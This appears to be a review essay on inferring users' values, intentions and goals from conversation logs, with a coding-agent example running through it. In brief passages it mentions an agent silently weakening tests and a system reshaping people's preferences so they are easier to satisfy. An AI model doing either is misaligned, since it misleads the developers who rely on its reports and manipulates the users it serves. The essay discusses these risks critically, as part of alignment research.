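*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes a system that infers values from chats between people. Its model can answer "No data" for a value, because in early tests without that option, models gave artificially low ratings to values that nobody had discussed.

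Yun's participants also found the opposite error, in which the model gave too much weight to a passing remark. One participant had mentioned eating a cheap but good kebab, and the model cited this as evidence that wealth didn't matter to him, though he had rated it 5. Another wrote, "I literally exist as if I'm embarrassed to exist." The model inferred that avoiding shame mattered very much to her and rated it 6, but she rated it 3 because she didn't much care what other people thought of her.

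The model also tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition and power, which Yun and colleagues suspect comes from its training data. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in three other models. When not instructed to favour either side, they leaned towards self-direction over security and, less strongly, towards universalism over power. This could explain part of the bias, because a model with little evidence about a user may attribute its own leanings to them. But the study used simulated users and measured the values that the models expressed, not those they attributed to people.

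### An explanation that changed someone's mind

When the participant read the model's reasons for inferring that he didn't care about national security, he began to agree: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

The model's output gave the participant no new information except that the subject hadn't come up. He may still have learned something about himself, but people can care a great deal about things they seldom think about, such as having clean water. The model's explanations were also fluent and written in the first person, as if the participant were speaking, which may have made them harder to reject.

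Another participant handled a similar disagreement better. She had given caring for nature a 5, and the model had given it a 2. She still thought she cared a lot, but the model's low rating made her notice a gap between her values and her behaviour, and she admitted that she wasn't doing much for nature.

People's approval of an inferred profile may not show that it is accurate. Participants filled in the questionnaire before they saw any explanations, so the comparison with their ratings is sound. But 13 of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values, and some of them may have been persuaded by good writing or by statements that would fit almost anyone (the Forer effect).

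Yun and colleagues suggest that systems show the reasons for and against an inference, how uncertain it is, and the messages it is based on. Researchers could also directly measure how persuasive the explanations are by giving some participants a well-written explanation for a deliberately wrong rating and counting how many accept it. They could tell the participants afterward what was done.

### Different values for different people

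Day's information about each participant came from only one relationship, and people don't show the same values to everyone. Koo and colleagues studied these differences using 79 chat logs from 18 people. Each log contained conversations with one person or group, such as a friend, a parent or colleagues on a project.

The system splits the log into separate conversations wherever two hours pass without a message. A language model rates each conversation for the ten basic values, from 1 to 5 or "No data". It also estimates how informative the conversation is and how clearly each value appears in it, and the system gives ratings more weight when these estimates are higher. For example, if a long argument about politics gets a 5 for universalism with a weight of 0.9, and a quick exchange about dinner gets a 2 with a weight of 0.1, the weighted average is 4.7, whereas a simple average would be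 3.5.

To test the profiles, the researchers held back some conversations and tried to match each one to the right relationship using only its value ratings. They succeeded 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance. The profiles therefore differed between relationships but overlapped a lot.

Before seeing any results, participants also judged whether they showed more of a particular value in one relationship than in another. Excluding neutral answers, 71.2% of their judgements agreed with the system's about which relationship showed more of the value. But the researchers asked each person only about the largest differences the system had found, so agreement on smaller differences would probably be lower.

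The ratings also followed Schwartz's circle, in that neighbouring values tended to rise together and opposing values tended to move apart. This support is weaker than it may seem, because the model was prompted to act as an assistant specialising in Schwartz's theory and may have reproduced the pattern from the theory rather than from the conversations.

A person's role explained some of the differences. One participant had uploaded chats from two group projects. He showed more power and less benevolence in the project he led, and the reverse in the one where he was an ordinary member. He thought this was because leading involved directing people. A system that had only the log from the project he led might have inferred that he enjoyed power.

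Koo and colleagues call these "demonstrated values" and don't treat them as estimates of what a person values in general. One participant said that achievement mattered much more to him than his chats suggested. To find out what someone values overall, a system would need to know which differences in demonstrated values come from a particular relationship and which values persist across many relationships.

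### Whether work logs would be enough

Neither study used conversations with a coding agent, and Yun's results probably wouldn't carry over unchanged. Her participants were in their twenties and averaged 23, and the researchers recruited them through personal and professional networks. Day also kept asking about their lives. Only 16.3% of the topics the system extracted from the chats were about work, while people, lifestyle and leisure made up 64%.

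A coding log would contain much less evidence of the user's values. A developer might mention her children or her politics while fixing a test, but she has little reason to. More work logs wouldn't necessarily help, because ten more sessions about invoices may add no evidence of how much she values tradition or friendship. If the system also treated her silence on a subject as indifference to it, it could conclude that she cared about little except her job.

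Her job would also shape the values that did appear. If she insists on choosing a program's design herself, she may value self-direction, or she may just know the project better than the agent does. One of Koo's participants was surprised that she showed a lot of self-direction with her boss. After rereading the chats, she decided that this reflected how much freedom her boss gave her.

The same rating can also mean different things at work. Another participant compared her scores for security in two work relationships. One reflected her caution when asking permission to launch a study, and the other reflected her concern about data privacy. A developer who asks her agent to check everything twice might be cautious by nature, or might work for a bank that requires it. The agent wouldn't need to know which for many decisions, because the norms of her role may be enough to guide it.

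Work logs may still be useful for inferring a few values. Achievement, which had one of the higher kappas in Yun's study, seems more likely to come up at work than tradition. Researchers could test this by having developers fill in Schwartz's questionnaire and then inferring the answers from their coding logs. They would need to compare the results with a prediction based on the average developer, since people who choose the same profession may have similar values.

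### Values that the assistant brings up

*Values in the Wild* (2025), a study by Anthropic researchers, mainly examined the assistant's side of the conversation. It catalogued 3,307 values that Claude models expressed in hundreds of thousands of real conversations. Many of these values depended on the subject. For example, Claude tended to bring up healthy boundaries when people asked for relationship advice, and historical accuracy when they asked about controversial events.

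Users' values are harder to infer from a log when users may be repeating the assistant's words. If Claude recommends setting healthy boundaries and the user replies, "Yes, boundaries are important to me," she may be stating a value she has always held or just agreeing with sensible advice. Her reply would be better evidence if she had raised the subject herself. A catalogue of expressed values also can't show what users value outside the conversation. To learn that, researchers would have to ask them, as Yun and colleagues did.

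### Principles from people's stated reasons

There is no questionnaire like Schwartz's for moral values that would settle what a person thinks an AI system ought to do. One alternative is to collect the reasons people give for their judgements and turn them into principles. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this called Grounded Constitutional AI, where a "constitution" is a list of written principles for training a model.

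One example shows why an annotator's reasons help in inferring principles. A user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one answer, the chatbot asks the user to rephrase this in English. In the other, it says that it doesn't know the words "flurk" and "glooben" and asks for more context. An annotator preferred the second answer. A system given only this choice might infer a principle about giving more detail. But the annotator had written that the first answer was a little snarky and that asking for English seemed dismissive, so a principle about tone would fit better.

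The method has four main steps:

1. A language model rewrites people's reasons as general principles, such as "use structured and specific information to improve clarity".
2. The system groups principles with similar meanings.
3. A language model summarises the most typical principles in each group.
4. The system scores each summary by how well it predicts which answers people chose, and keeps the best ones.

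A principle's score is its number of correct predictions divided by nine more than the number of relevant comparisons. A principle that is right in 70 of 100 relevant comparisons scores 70/109, or 64%, while one that is right in all five scores 5/14, or 36%. Adding nine prevents a principle from ranking highly because of a few lucky predictions.

This scoring also disadvantages moral principles that seldom come up. Bell and colleagues counted keywords in the reasons people gave for choosing between answers and found words related to ethics in only 1.8% of them and words related to fairness in 0.7%. In a separate survey that asked people what principles AI should follow, the figures were 9.1% and 11.5%. The researchers point out that people rarely mention a principle the model already follows. For example, users have no reason to object to insults if an assistant never insults anyone.

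Conversation logs can miss values that users have had no reason to mention. A developer may care about honesty but never have written about it because her agent has always reported test results honestly. To capture such values, Bell and colleagues took five of the ten principles in their constitution from the survey, where people had stated their values directly.

They then asked 51 people to compare this constitution with one that an earlier method had learned from choices alone. For personal use, 41 preferred the new one, and 43 rated it as more morally grounded. But the new constitution drew on the survey principles as well as people's reasons, so the test can't show how much the reasons contributed. Many participants who preferred it mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, which were more common in the survey than in the reasons. When 50 other people rated the principles one at a time,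 the new ones did no better than the old ones.

The constitution also describes a group, so it can't show what any one user believes. Two people may give the same reason and mean different things by it. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions might explain the same data equally well. They treat their principles only as candidates and recommend checking them with the people affected before using them to train a model.

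A coding agent could do something similar for one person. When the developer says she doesn't want her team thinking broken software works, the agent could record a principle such as "Don't give colleagues a false impression of whether the software works." That summarizes her words fairly but may be too broad. She might want the agent to correct a misleading test report but not to message her colleagues about every unfinished feature. The agent could show her the principle with the message it came from and ask when she wants it to apply.

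## Proposals for two-way alignment between users and AI systems

A coding agent can show a developer the principle it has inferred from her messages and ask her when that principle applies. The agent then no longer has to rely on the log alone, because she can correct the principle, and she learns how the agent has understood her. Some researchers want such exchanges to become a normal part of working with AI systems.

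### A framework with two directions

Shen and colleagues call two-way alignment "bidirectional alignment". Their review started with 34,213 publications from January 2019 to January 2024 and kept 411, which 13 researchers classified.

The resulting framework has two directions, each with two research questions. Aligning AI to humans means using what people specify to train, steer and customise AI systems. Aligning humans to AI means helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to those systems. Shen and colleagues also want people to be able to spot a system's mistakes and step in, rather than accept whatever it does.

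| Direction | Research question | Example with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI to humans | Which values matter, and how do people specify them? | The developer states a rule about honest test reports |
| AI to humans | How can designers build those values into AI? | The agent follows her rule in later sessions |
| Humans to AI | How do people learn to understand and criticise AI? | She learns to check whether the agent has weakened a test |
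| Humans to AI | How do people and society change their behaviour in response? | She puts more detail in her requests |

The last question matters for inference from logs. If the developer used to write one-line requests and now lists five constraints each time, she may have become fussier, or she may only have learned what this agent tends to get wrong. To tell the difference, a system would need some idea of what she believes about the agent.

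Shen and colleagues choose values as the main target of alignment, largely because of Gabriel's argument. They define values in moral terms, but their list of 69 builds on Schwartz's theory, so it includes wealth and an exciting life. A system that used the whole list could confuse personal values with moral ones.

Choosing values as the target also doesn't make them easier to infer. The review found that researchers had seldom studied implicit feedback, such as the options people discard. It proposes systems that guess a user's values and check those guesses during a conversation, but it doesn't build one.

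In *Position*, a paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should define alignment explicitly and treat it as two-way and changing. They find large gaps in research on long-term interaction, on modelling people's values and on mutual understanding. *Constructive Alignment* describes this line of work as "largely descriptive". That is a fair description of *Position*, which reviews and organises existing research and recommends more, but doesn't test whether a two-way system serves people better than an ordinary one. Other groups have tested some parts of such a system separately.

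### Asking about missing details

The simplest two-way step is a clarifying question. *Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark for this, called IN3. GPT-4 wrote the tasks and suggested what each one left out. Human annotators then decided whether each task was vague, which details were missing and how much each detail mattered on a scale of 1 to 3. For "Locate the best yoga class in my city", the city rates a 3 because the search can't start without it, and the meaning of "best" rates a 2.

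The researchers also trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on conversations between two copies of GPT-4, one of which played the user. The trained model, Mistral-Interact, decides whether a request is vague. It asks about one thing at a time, usually with suggested answers, and then summarises the user's goal for an agent to carry out. People with an undergraduate education discussed the 108 test tasks with each model.

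| Measure | Mistral-7B | GPT-4 | Mistral-Interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly judged whether the task was vague | 49.07% | 82.41% | 85.19% |
| Asked about missing details rated 3 | 68.42% | 75.22% | 72.28% |
| Asked about missing details rated 2 | 56.94% | 63.14% | 67.08% |
| Asked about missing details rated 1 | 23.08% | 37.50% | 27.94% |
| Rounds of conversation per task | 1.62 | 2.69 | 4.15 |

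All the scores for judging vagueness are below 88%, the score a model would get by always answering "vague", since annotators labelled 95 of the 108 tasks as vague. IN3 has only 13 clear tasks, too few to show much about whether a model avoids unnecessary questions.

Mistral-Interact also seems to have asked many unnecessary questions. The average vague task had 3.68 missing details, and the rates in the table imply that the model asked about 2.4 of them. But it asked about 4.5 details per task in all, so nearly half of the details it asked about weren't on the annotators' list. Some of those may have been useful questions that the annotators hadn't thought of.

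Qian and colleagues tested whether the answers helped by giving an agent ten of the vague tasks, once as first written and once with the summary of what the user wanted. With the summary, the share of the agent's subtasks that users judged unnecessary fell from 22.22% to 1.85%. This shows that an agent plans better when it knows more, although users judged both plans against the detailed goal, which the agent had not seen when it planned from the vague task. The comparison also does not count the time users spent answering.

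### When a question is worth asking

In the earlier example of the out-of-date test, the developer's answer settled the matter. Often an answer only reduces the chance of a mistake. On average, a question saves the user time if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > c

where p₀ is the chance of a wrong guess without the question, p₁ is the chance after it, L is what a wrong guess costs and c is what the question costs.

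Suppose a wrong guess wastes five minutes of the developer's time and each question takes her 20 seconds to answer. Asking whether the test is out of date cuts the chance of a mistake from 30% to 10%, which saves her 60 seconds on average, so the agent should ask. Asking where the fix should go would then cut the chance from 10% to 6%, but that saves only 12 seconds on average, so the agent should make its best guess. If a wrong guess wasted an hour instead, the second question would save 144 seconds on average, so the agent should ask it.

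A designer can estimate these times, but an interruption can also break the user's concentration and annoy them. A question that is worth asking once can become tiresome if the agent asks it at the start of every session.

### Checking activity against a stated intention

If a user states her intention at the start, the system only has to judge whether her behaviour fits it, rather than infer the intention from her behaviour. In *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an assistant called INA that makes this judgement to help people avoid distractions.

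The user types an intention such as "study", and INA asks up to two clarifying questions, such as which subject and which materials. Every two seconds, a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compares a screenshot with the clarified intention and gives a distraction score from 0 to 1. If the score stays at 0.5 or above for four seconds, INA politely asks whether the user would like to return to her task. It repeats the question every 30 seconds until she does, and then praises her.

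Users can also state an intention to rest. If someone says she wants to relax with YouTube, INA treats her work messages as a distraction. INA therefore avoids some of the paternalism of a system that decides how people should spend their time.

To test the detector, two of the researchers recorded themselves doing 50 tasks. They mixed the recordings in pairs, so that parts of one task appeared as distractions from another. This produced about 77 hours of activity.

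| What INA had to go on | Accuracy | Distractions it caught | Distraction judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first statement | 80.5% | 62.9% | 89.7% |
| The statement and clarifying answers | 87.1% | 74.8% | 94.9% |
| The statement and feedback | 84.5% | 67.7% | 95.9% |
| All three | 87.8% | 75.5% | 95.9% |

This is better evidence for clarifying questions than IN3's, because it compares the same system with and without the answers. Feedback added little once INA had the answers, even though the simulated user corrected every false alarm, which real people wouldn't do. The test is easier than real life in that planning a winter holiday is an obvious departure from studying. Drifting from one lecture video to a slightly less relevant one is harder to detect.

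Choi and colleagues then had 22 people use each of three programs for a week. One only logged their activity, one asked for their intention and repeated it every 25 minutes, and the third was INA.

| Measure | Logging only | Simple reminder | INA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time off task, as estimated by the detector | – | 16.6% | 10.4% |
| How well activity matched the intention (1 to 5, self-rated) | – | 4.23 | 4.44 |
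| Concentration (1 to 5, self-rated) | 2.90 | 3.34 | 3.74 |
| Freedom from disruption (1 to 5, self-rated) | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.09 |

INA probably helped people keep to their intentions, but the drop in time off task is partly in doubt because INA's own method produced the estimates. The reminder asked no clarifying questions, so the detector had less information about what its users meant to do. Judging by the figures from the earlier test, clarifying answers cut false alarms from about 6% of on-task moments to about 3%, so some of the drop could come from fewer false alarms. People also rated INA higher, though only slightly for how well their activity matched their intention.

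The simple reminder did better than logging alone on concentration, so stating an intention may help even if no AI system checks it. INA had an extra benefit but was also more disruptive. In interviews, 41% of participants complained that INA broke their flow or added to their load. The same share thought the clarifying questions had supported their intentions, while 36% found answering them a burden. One participant recalled thinking, "Why am I inputting this again?"

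Stated intentions can also go out of date. If the developer says she will fix the invoice test and then discovers that customers can't pay, switching to the payment bug is sensible. INA would detect that she had left her stated task and might keep prompting her to return to it until she updated her intention or told it that it was wrong.

### Showing users what the system inferred

INA's notifications show users what it has inferred, for example that they are focused on online shopping, and users can mark the inference as right or wrong with one click. If they mark it wrong, a language model infers why and adds a short note to INA's instructions, such as a note to score YouTube searches for lectures lower.

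This makes correction easy, but people didn't do it often. They rated 161 notifications in about 450 hours of use, about one every three hours, and marked 31% of them as incorrect. They may have been more likely to respond when INA had surprised them, so 31% isn't a reliable error rate. Because people responded so seldom, a system shouldn't treat silence as agreement. INA kept each piece of feedback for only a day, and some participants were frustrated that they had to repeat their corrections.

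A coding agent could keep corrections for longer if it also recorded where they apply. Suppose its user model contains "prefers small patches" because a developer rejected a large patch before a release. The agent could show her that sentence, the message it was inferred from, and the projects where it plans to use it. She might change it to "prefers small patches in the week before a release". A yes-or-no button would not have captured this condition, because the original sentence was partly right.

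However, Shen and colleagues cite a study by Shen and Huang in which explanations that AI researchers considered effective did not help people detect an AI system's mistakes. A fluent explanation can also persuade a user to accept a wrong inference, as may have happened to the man who came to agree that he didn't care about national security. It would be safer to ask the developer how big she likes patches to be before showing her what the agent has inferred.

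Researchers could test the value of corrections by having some users edit their user models while others only read them, then comparing how well the edited and unedited models predict users' later choices. The test would be imperfect because a user who has just written down a preference may try harder to follow it.

### When a question changes the answer

That problem applies to two-way alignment in general. If interaction partly creates preferences, as *Constructive Alignment* argues, then even asking about a preference can change it. For example, people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when they had no strong view beforehand. They also judge a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told the equivalent number who die.

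Clarifying questions may have similar effects. Mistral-Interact suggested answers for 84% of the details it asked about. If someone has never thought about what makes a yoga class "the best", offering her "top rated" or "4+ stars" may give her a standard she didn't have. One INA user had entered only that she wanted to draft an application to an ethics board. When INA asked which part, she replied that she would write the research purpose. She was pleased that her rough intention had become more concrete, but she may have decided on that part only when asked, in which case a system would be wrong to record it as her original intention.

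*Constructive Alignment* presents a mathematical model in which a person's preferences and beliefs can change depending on what the AI system does and how it presents information. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward function stays the same while the world changes. When preferences can change, a system that tries only to satisfy them could succeed by making them easier to satisfy.

The paper therefore proposes five limits on how a system may influence people:

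- It shouldn't create lasting conflict between what someone wants now and her deeper commitments.
- She should still endorse the result when she looks back on it.
- Her preferences shouldn't change too much or too fast because of the system.
- The system shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limit on how much preferences may change is the most relevant to logs. The paper measures the system's influence as the distance between the preferences people are expected to have with the system and those they would have under a baseline. It caps both the total over time and the change at any one step.

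Suppose developers accept 30% of large patches when they start using an agent and 70% six months later. If similar developers with a different agent went from 30% to 45%, the first agent's influence would account for about 25 points of the 40-point rise. A log from one developer can show the rise but not how much of it the agent caused, so researchers need a comparison group.

Evaluating the agent also requires choosing a baseline, which could be a tool that makes no suggestions or a human colleague. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that this choice is partly moral and that the baseline may differ between settings.

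Looking back isn't a perfect safeguard either, because a developer whom the agent has talked into liking large patches may sincerely endorse the change afterwards. Limiting the agent's influence helps, but a strict limit could also prevent good changes, such as learning to write better tests. A stricter proposal by Carroll and colleagues would allow only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. *Constructive Alignment* objects that such a system would often do nothing.

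The paper reports no experiment, and it leaves open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits. Its argument is still a good reason not to assume that the user's latest answer settles what she wants.

### Who supplied the goal

Researchers can estimate from conversations how much an AI system contributes to its users' goals. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called CoTrace, which uses language models to break a goal into specific requirements and trace each one to the messages that led to it. For a travel plan, the overall goal might be a day in Manhattan, and one requirement might be a rest stop after lunch. CoTrace also looks for indirect influence, such as when the user adds a requirement after seeing a draft.

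The researchers applied CoTrace to 638 conversations with chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI made 11% to 26% of the contributions that shaped goals, depending on the task, but it supplied a larger share of the specific requirements. For three kinds of task, they also compared the conversations with logs from more autonomous agents.

| Task | Requirements from the AI, chatbots | Requirements from the AI, agents |
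|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 33.11% | 5.33% |
| Data analysis | 47.03% | 5.56% |
| Planning | 37.74% | 18.35% |

People mostly choose the direction, while chatbots fill in many of the details. Agents contribute a smaller share of the requirements than chatbots, which is surprising because they act more independently. The chatbot and agent logs came from different people and models, but the pattern also appeared in simulations that used the same models in both settings. When agents had to send a message before each action, their share rose from 24.5% to 42.9% because they described their plans more often. An agent that works silently may still make many decisions, and CoTrace could miss those that never come up in the conversation.

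When the researchers encouraged simulated users to be vague, the AI's share of the requirements rose from about 31% to 70%. In one case, the user suggested a couple of possible topics for a review of related research, and the AI then decided that the review had to be a single narrative without subheadings. If a user model recorded "prefers reviews without subheadings" after that session, it would attribute the AI's choice to the user.

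Influence can also be less direct. Kim and colleagues examined 30 requirements that users stated themselves after the AI had influenced them in some way. In 60% of these cases, the user noticed something to add or change after the AI produced a draft or something similar. The user may have wanted this all along without thinking to mention it, or the draft may have given her the idea.

People aren't always aware of how work was divided between them and an AI system. After ten participants planned a trip with an AI system and looked at CoTrace's analysis of the conversation, their ratings of how much of the work they had carried out themselves fell by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Their ratings of how much they had shaped the goals rose by 0.2 on average, although individual ratings moved up or down by a full point. One participant agreed with the final plan but said that she "didn't necessarily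 make the micro decisions". The study was small, and seeing CoTrace's scores may have swayed the participants' ratings. CoTrace was more than 90% accurate in manual checks, but deciding what influenced a person will always involve some guesswork.

A goal that the assistant suggested, like a value it brought up, is weak evidence of what the user wanted beforehand. Suppose 30% of developers who ask an agent to fix an invoice test also want a test for refunds. The agent offers to add one, and 95% of those who wanted it accept, but so do 70% of the others, because they see no harm in it. If a developer accepts, the probability that she wanted the test beforehand rises only from 30% to 37%. Now suppose the agent doesn't mention refunds, and 40% of those who want the test ask for it, while 2% of the others think of it during the session and ask. A request then raises the probability from 30% to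 90%.

A user model could record whether the user raised a goal herself, accepted a suggestion or just didn't object to one. The agent can still act on goals she has accepted. If she agrees to a refund test, for example, the agent has permission to add it this time, but it shouldn't assume that she will want one in her next project.

### Agreed norms for an assistant's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes making alignment depend less on working out what each user wants. It argues that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them.

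One objection to treating preferences as the basis of alignment is that a preference doesn't capture the full meaning of a value, much as a choice between two answers doesn't record the reason for it. Another is that some values may have no common scale. A developer might care about both honesty and loyalty to her team, with no fixed amount of one that makes up for a loss of the other. A third is that theories of rational choice don't determine which preferences are morally acceptable.

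One agreed standard for a coding agent might be never to weaken a test without telling the people who rely on it. The agent could follow this standard without inferring whether a particular developer cares about honesty, though it would still need to make other inferences about the developer's goals.

| Goal | Would the agent still need to infer it? |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Yes, because it has to know which of her instructions still apply |
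| Intention | Yes, because the standard doesn't reveal whether the test is out of date |
| Preference | Only where the standards leave a choice, such as how long an explanation should be |
| Desire | Sometimes, because a duty to warn users requires some idea of what they don't know |
| Interest | Less often, if the standards already list the harms to avoid |
| Value | Rarely, because the main moral limits would apply whatever she believes |

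Role-based standards also protect people who aren't in the conversation. The developer's colleagues can't correct the agent's model of her, but they could have a say in the standards. The agent would also find it harder to change the standards by influencing one user, though years of using AI systems could still affect what people will agree to.

Reaching agreement would be difficult. A company might want its agents to report every weakened test to a manager, while its developers might see this as surveillance. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution already set standards for an assistant's role, but OpenAI and Anthropic have the final say over what goes into them.

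Even an agreed standard needs interpretation. If the developer asks the agent to update a test because invoice totals now leave out tax, the agent has to decide whether the change would weaken the test or correct it. That depends on what the program is meant to do, and the developer may be the only person who knows.
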